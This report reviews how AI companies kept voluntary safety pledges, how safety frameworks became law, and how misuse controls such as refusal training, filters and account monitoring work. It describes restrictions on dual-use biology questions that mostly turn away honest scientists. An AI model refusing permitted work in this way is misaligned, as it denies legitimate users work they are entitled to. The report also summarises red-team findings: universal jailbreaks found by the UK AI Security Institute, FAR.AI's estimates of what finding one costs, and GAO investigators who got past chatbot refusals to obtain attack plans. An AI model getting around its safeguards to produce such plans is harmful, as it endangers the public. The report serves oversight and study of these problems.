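Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, carried out the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The indicators included whether a company had outsiders attack its models and whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal a model. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others.

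The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, which matters a great deal for misuse because a thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and none met all three. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits these scores. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every danger the White House had named, and only those two had agreements that let a government institute examine their models.

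The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but it was inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so mostly passed without doing anything. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%, largely because many followed the shared standard for provenance records. *The Washington Post* found in 2025 that platforms seldom showed those records to viewers, so a company could formally keep this promise without helping anyone recognise a fake.

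The 53% reflects what companies have publicly shown they did, so it doesn't mean that they broke half of their promises. Two companies might keep an equally close watch on employees who could copy a model, but if one describes its programme on its website and the other keeps quiet to avoid helping thieves, only the first gets the point. Wang and colleagues consider it a design flaw that the commitments generally didn't require companies to publish what they had done. Some of the credit was generous, though. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

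It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The researchers searched from January 2023, six months before anyone signed, and OpenAI had already hired outsiders to attack GPT-4 before releasing it that March. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The first group had only two more months to act, so Wang and colleagues think the promises fitted its existing business better. Several later signatories, such as Palantir, mostly don't develop their own models, so guarding model weights is less relevant to them.

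The July 2023 commitments were also narrow, covering only models more powerful overall than any released by then, including GPT-4. A company could therefore keep selling a model that fraudsters already used without breaking its promise. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one, so it applied to companies behind the leaders but still excluded everything already on sale.

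In an earlier check, in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories, and six replied. She found that companies had made progress on testing their own models by attacking them, on watermarks and on safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. The two checks largely agree, though both depend on what companies chose to disclose.

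### Promises about elections and safety frameworks

The Munich accord was even harder to check, because its signatories promised mainly to try to detect deceptive election content and respond to it appropriately, and the accord didn't define an appropriate response. In 2025, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, criticised the accord's lack of accountability, because companies did not have to report their progress in a common form and nobody independent verified it.

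Meta reported in December 2024 that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. The figure is reassuring but limited, because fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post and Meta was reporting on itself. It also does not show that the accord worked, since propagandists may have found ordinary lies and old photographs just as effective.

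By contrast, outsiders can easily check whether a company has published the framework it promised at Seoul. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, all of them signatories. The other eight signatories, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral, had therefore not kept the simplest part of the promise months after the deadline. Some of them may have thought their models weren't dangerous enough to need a framework, but the promise to publish one had no such exception.

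Publishing a framework is only a first step, because each company sets its own thresholds. If a model comes close to a threshold, the company can pay for stronger protections, hold the model back, or decide the threshold was wrong and move it. Moving the threshold costs the least and doesn't obviously break the Seoul promise.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded the largest AI developers regularly since 2024. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and anything near zero is an F.

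The table compares these scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July. The last column gives the 2026 grade for safety frameworks, the part of the index closest to the Seoul promise.

| Company | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
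| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D-) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 (D-) | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the institute reported that Z.ai had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a full one. Four months later Mistral signed the Paris call. xAI had a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Without one, the framework would not have stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, even if its thresholds had covered such images.

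Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as evidence that the voluntary system was eroding. The overall scores don't clearly show this, since six of the seven companies graded in both summers scored slightly higher in 2026. But such small changes mean little, because the institute had changed some indicators and the experts chose how much weight to give each one. The stronger evidence is the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line.

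The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement calling for that ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics, although two indicators can't account for the gap between a C+ and an F. The review panel was more independent than the institute, but its members' individual grades are secret, so outsiders can't see whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade. Wang and colleagues have no comparable campaign and used a different method, and they also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three, which makes the ranking more believable than the exact grades.

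Many of the index's 37 indicators have little to do with malicious use, but companies did better on those that do than their overall grades suggest. The institute credited OpenAI for regularly reporting the malicious uses it had disrupted, Google DeepMind for its strong watermarks, and Meta for rewarding people who report flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

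The most debated change was Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was an early example of a frontier safety framework. It set out levels of capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the protections each level required. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause. The policy therefore went beyond a statement of values, because pausing would be expensive and the company had committed to it in advance.

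Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than the company had hoped when it wrote the first version. A single company probably could not provide some of the protections needed for the most capable models, such as security strong enough to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

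The last argument is strong for misuse. Hackers don't care which company's model they use, so a pause at Anthropic would protect few of their victims if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards a month later. Dropping the pledge openly was also more honest than keeping it in the policy and ignoring it when a pause was due.

But the companies were already competing when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and the purpose of committing in advance is to keep the promise when competition makes that hard. The new condition may also rarely be met, because the leading companies are usually close together. If each will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to take shortcuts. The index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

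Other companies had already made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. No company committed to going first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the offers depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

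All four companies had also promised at Seoul not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. The promise made no exception for what competitors did. None of the four has formally withdrawn from it, although their own policies have become weaker.

After the change, Anthropic still gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, the model with strong hacking abilities, even though the new policy would have made it easier to argue for a wider release. Outsiders can't tell how much the policy, the company's reputation or fear of the government contributed to that decision.

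### Where promises became law

The companies that signed in 2023 said their commitments would last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The United States still has no general federal law on frontier models, but the European Union and several American states have made parts of those commitments legally binding.

The EU's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. The developers of the most capable models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties are similar to the White House commitments, including the one to protect model weights, on which companies had scored worst. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever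 is higher.

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models.

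These laws seem to have done more than the Seoul deadline to get companies to keep the Seoul promise. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance dates approached. The timing doesn't prove that the laws were the cause, since new models would also have required updates. But xAI, which had shown little interest in voluntary safety work, had an obvious reason to write more once a regulator would read its framework.

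The laws also apply to companies that signed nothing, such as DeepSeek, if they offer models in the EU. The laws also assign someone to check compliance. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories set no common testing method. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. A board that learns of a weakness can order repairs, but the public may never hear of it. The Accord's drafters acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify" the measures in law one day.

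However, most of the new duties concern catastrophes. California's law focuses on incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a developer's model helped thousands of fraudsters steal $2,000 from each of many unconnected victims, that part of the law would probably not apply, even if the losses totaled more than $1 billion.

California also leaves companies to write most of their own rules. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It was free to change this voluntary policy because it had written a separate framework to comply with the law, but the law would not have prevented the same change to that framework either.

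The most forceful intervention of 2026 did not depend on any of these promises. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos that was ready for release under the company's own rules. Within days the US Commerce Department used export-control rules to order Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

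## What do developers do against misuse today, and what made them do it?

Most of the promises, and most of the laws that followed, leave developers to work out how to stop misuse. By late 2026 the large companies that run models on their own computers had adopted similar controls, though some had put far more work into them than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists three layers: training the model to refuse, filtering, and looking for abuse afterwards so that staff can disrupt it. Companies set a usage policy before applying these layers, and may later share or publish what they have found.

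### What happens to a harmful request

Asking a chatbot to write text messages that appear to come from a bank breaks the developer's usage policy, the rules on forbidden uses that customers accept when they open an account. The policy won't stop a scammer, who probably hasn't read it, but it gives the developer grounds to close his account. The staff who build the other controls also use it to decide what to look for.

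Next he has to get past the model's training. Developers show a model many harmful requests and reward it for declining them, so that it tends to decline similar ones later. But an employee of a real bank might ask for nearly the same message. The model can't identify the user, though the company may know something about the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

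A filter is a separate program, usually a much smaller model, that checks the request before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks anything that looks harmful. Some filters need little training data. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes one trained on only 600 example requests, half about designing toxins and half about harmless proteins. The filter cut harmful answers to 0.5% or less for each of 32 models. All the examples came from one protein database, so the result is good evidence that a filter can catch plain requests but weak evidence about disguised ones.

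Companies use refusal training and filters together because one may stop a harmful request that the other misses. If each missed one harmful request in 20, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 400 would get past both. In practice their mistakes overlap, and a determined attacker looks for requests that both miss.

*BioTIER* (2026) points out that a company with settings strict enough to refuse broad categories of biology requests will also turn away honest scientists, but looser settings may help an attacker.

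Some misuse is visible only across many requests. One message in a bank's name looks ordinary, but 5,000 messages in the names of 12 banks do not. Companies therefore monitor accounts, and they can warn, limit or ban a customer. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* reports that, in cases involving biological research, Anthropic banned accounts, made refusals absolute, moved users to weaker models and watched for further attempts. The company could not always tell whether the scientists meant any harm.

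A fraudster banned by one company can open an account with a competitor, so companies sometimes share what they know about misuse. Anthropic says it passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It also published reports on misuse in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. OpenAI began publishing its own series a year before Anthropic did. Other companies can use these reports to look for the same tricks on their own services.

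Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, though, and says they are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. One of the seven harms in the September report is "illicit distillation", in which someone uses Claude's answers to copy its abilities into another model. This probably hurts Anthropic's business more than it hurts the public.

### How well do the controls work?

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, whose staff act as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says they had found one in every system they tested.

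But getting past the safeguards had become much harder. The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards with a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second's took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and a real attacker would also risk being banned while trying. These tests measure only whether the model complies, not whether its answer is accurate or a novice could use it.

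The progress was also very uneven. For one model, the experts needed five hours to get past the biology safeguards but only ten minutes to get past those for another kind of misuse. Biology safeguards also varied between companies, with one company's taking 30 minutes to get past and another's about ten times as long. So the man with the fake bank messages may face much weaker defences than someone asking about a virus. This is partly because he is less dangerous, and partly because more innocent requests resemble his, so a strict filter would annoy other customers more.

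More capable models were not reliably better protected. The institute found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It concluded that the effort and money a company had put into its defences mattered most.

FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, compared companies by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for their models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same attacks on four models, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

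| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 (for hacking alone, $24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |

The prices are for an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and little skill, so an expert might do better. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. The two models for which it found nothing may still be vulnerable, since in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time. The ranking is more useful than the dollar figures, and it matters because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another.

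In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the investigators triggered safeguards, such as refusals, in all four services, but got past them and had a workable plan from each within 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

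GAO's and FAR.AI's results are compatible because FAR.AI tested newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude and was looking for a jailbreak that worked on most harmful requests, while GAO needed only one plan from each service. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the companies. Anthropic's better objection was that GAO had not checked whether a chatbot gave its investigators any advantage over a search engine. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and got more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

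Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Meta claimed in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), but that number depends on which requests Meta tried. xAI once claimed that, even without filters, its model answered 0% of harmful requests, or 1% after a jailbreak. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this dubious because the model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. The post also criticizes a Google DeepMind report for including almost nothing about the safeguards on its model.

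### Models that users can change

Nearly all these controls work only if the developer runs the model. An open-weight model keeps only its refusal training, which users can remove by training the model further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers have done this and recovered dangerous information about pandemic agents. In the UK institute's tests, experts needed 20 minutes to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model and five hours for those of a well-defended closed one.

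The developer of an open-weight model can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the UK institute reported that this method was effective and selective for open-weight models that work with proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", since a user who has the missing data can train the model on it.

Good safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay misuse. In July 2026, the institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare, and cites an essay by Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use.

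### People who moved from the meetings to the companies

Toner also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and several of her co-authors had more direct influence on company policy. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Miles Brundage, the first author, joined OpenAI in 2018, was second author of its long account of the GPT-2 release, and worked on policy there until 2024. Allan Dafoe went to Google DeepMind and helped introduce its safety framework in 2024. He and Sebastian Farquhar, another 2018 co-author, also co-wrote the company's 2025 paper on AGI safety, which discusses misuse at length.

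These links show that people who worried about misuse in 2018 were later in a position to write the rules, though most of them probably held those views before any workshop.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all attended the 2017 Asilomar conference, but nine years later FAR.AI found the models from Altman's and Amodei's companies far harder to break than Hassabis's Gemini and Musk's Grok. All four men had heard the same arguments at Asilomar, so the difference in safeguards probably comes from later decisions, such as whom they hired and how much they let those people spend.

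The meetings' research agenda made one contribution, probably unintended, to preventing misuse. Much of the early work on beneficial AI was about getting machines to learn what people want. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method of training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies later adapted it to language models, and it became a standard way of teaching them to refuse harmful requests. The method also makes models more pleasant to use, so companies would very likely have adopted it even if nobody had misused a chatbot.

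### Practices from computer security, and pressure from outside

Monitoring, bans and threat reports come more from computer security and social media than from AI researchers. Security companies had long given hacking groups code names and published accounts of their methods. Anthropic does the same for what it calls Generative Threat Groups. OpenAI wrote its first report with Microsoft's threat intelligence team.

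In September 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre published a proposal for adapting responsible disclosure to AI safeguards, including programmes that pay outsiders for reporting ways around them. FAR.AI was already reporting flaws to developers. It had found that many leading models would try to persuade people of extreme views if a user asked, and it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions from all three companies did this much less. But when FAR.AI tested again in February 2026, GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse, according to its page *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*. A company may fix a flaw after an outsider reports it and then bring it back in the next model, unless its own staff keep testing for it.

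Governments have been the most persistent outside testers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute attack the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025. The institute says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses. Government testing is a rival explanation for the improvement, but not a wholly separate one, because the institute had recruited leading staff from DeepMind and Oxford by early 2024 and depends on companies volunteering for tests.

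The community also overlaps with the people who advise on regulation. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. The frontier model law that took effect in January 2026 does all three. Brundage and Toner were among the 24 people who reviewed the draft report, as was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles. Reviewers may have had very little influence on the text, and the report did not endorse any bill.

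Scandals bring faster but narrower changes. X changed Grok's image tool within days of the first official demands. After GAO's tests, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, described stronger protections. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, said one of her committee's first hearings in the new Congress would cover AI risks to homeland security.

### Biological-misuse filters, year by year

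Filters against biological misuse are the strongest controls in the UK institute's tests, so their history is the best documented example of what led developers to adopt controls.

The history of safeguards against biological misuse can't start with the 2018 report, because none of its scenarios involved a biological weapon made with AI. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outsiders test it, including specialists in biological risk. That July, Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out a large biological attack. The White House commitments that month and Anthropic's scaling policy in September both covered biological dangers. The UK institute began its evaluations in November.

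The danger became easier to measure during 2024. Early in the year, models did better than biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology questions. By the end of the year, models could write instructions for laboratory experiments that experts judged accurate. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI worked on stronger defences. OpenAI published a new way of training models to reason about its safety rules before they answer, and early in 2025 Anthropic published filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

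Anthropic put such filters on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a known weapon. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. The EU's duties for the most capable models took effect in August, and California's law the following January. The companies knew these laws were coming, so fear of regulation may have played a part, and so may fear of lawsuits after a disaster. But the same laws covered Google and xAI, whose models FAR.AI still found easy to break in July 2026. If regulation had been the main cause, the gap between the companies should have been smaller.

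The usual commercial pressures don't explain this well either. There had been no public scandal over a biological attack planned with a chatbot, and few customers would ask for a filter that sometimes blocks legitimate research. Anthropic and OpenAI most likely acted early because people inside them believed the danger was real. Some of those people came from the circle around the 2018 report, though their concern about biology must have come from elsewhere. Government testing probably explains more of what followed, because it gave the companies specific weaknesses to fix.

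In 2026 the filters spread and grew stricter. Anthropic gave its reasons in a September report, described in myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The protections on models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had mainly aimed to stop beginners from reproducing known biological weapons, since those models were far too weak to help with dangerous research. Anthropic's current models can assist with complex scientific work, so it restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions, including many that only a trained scientist would think of asking. Most of the people affected are honest biologists, who far outnumber people trying to build weapons.
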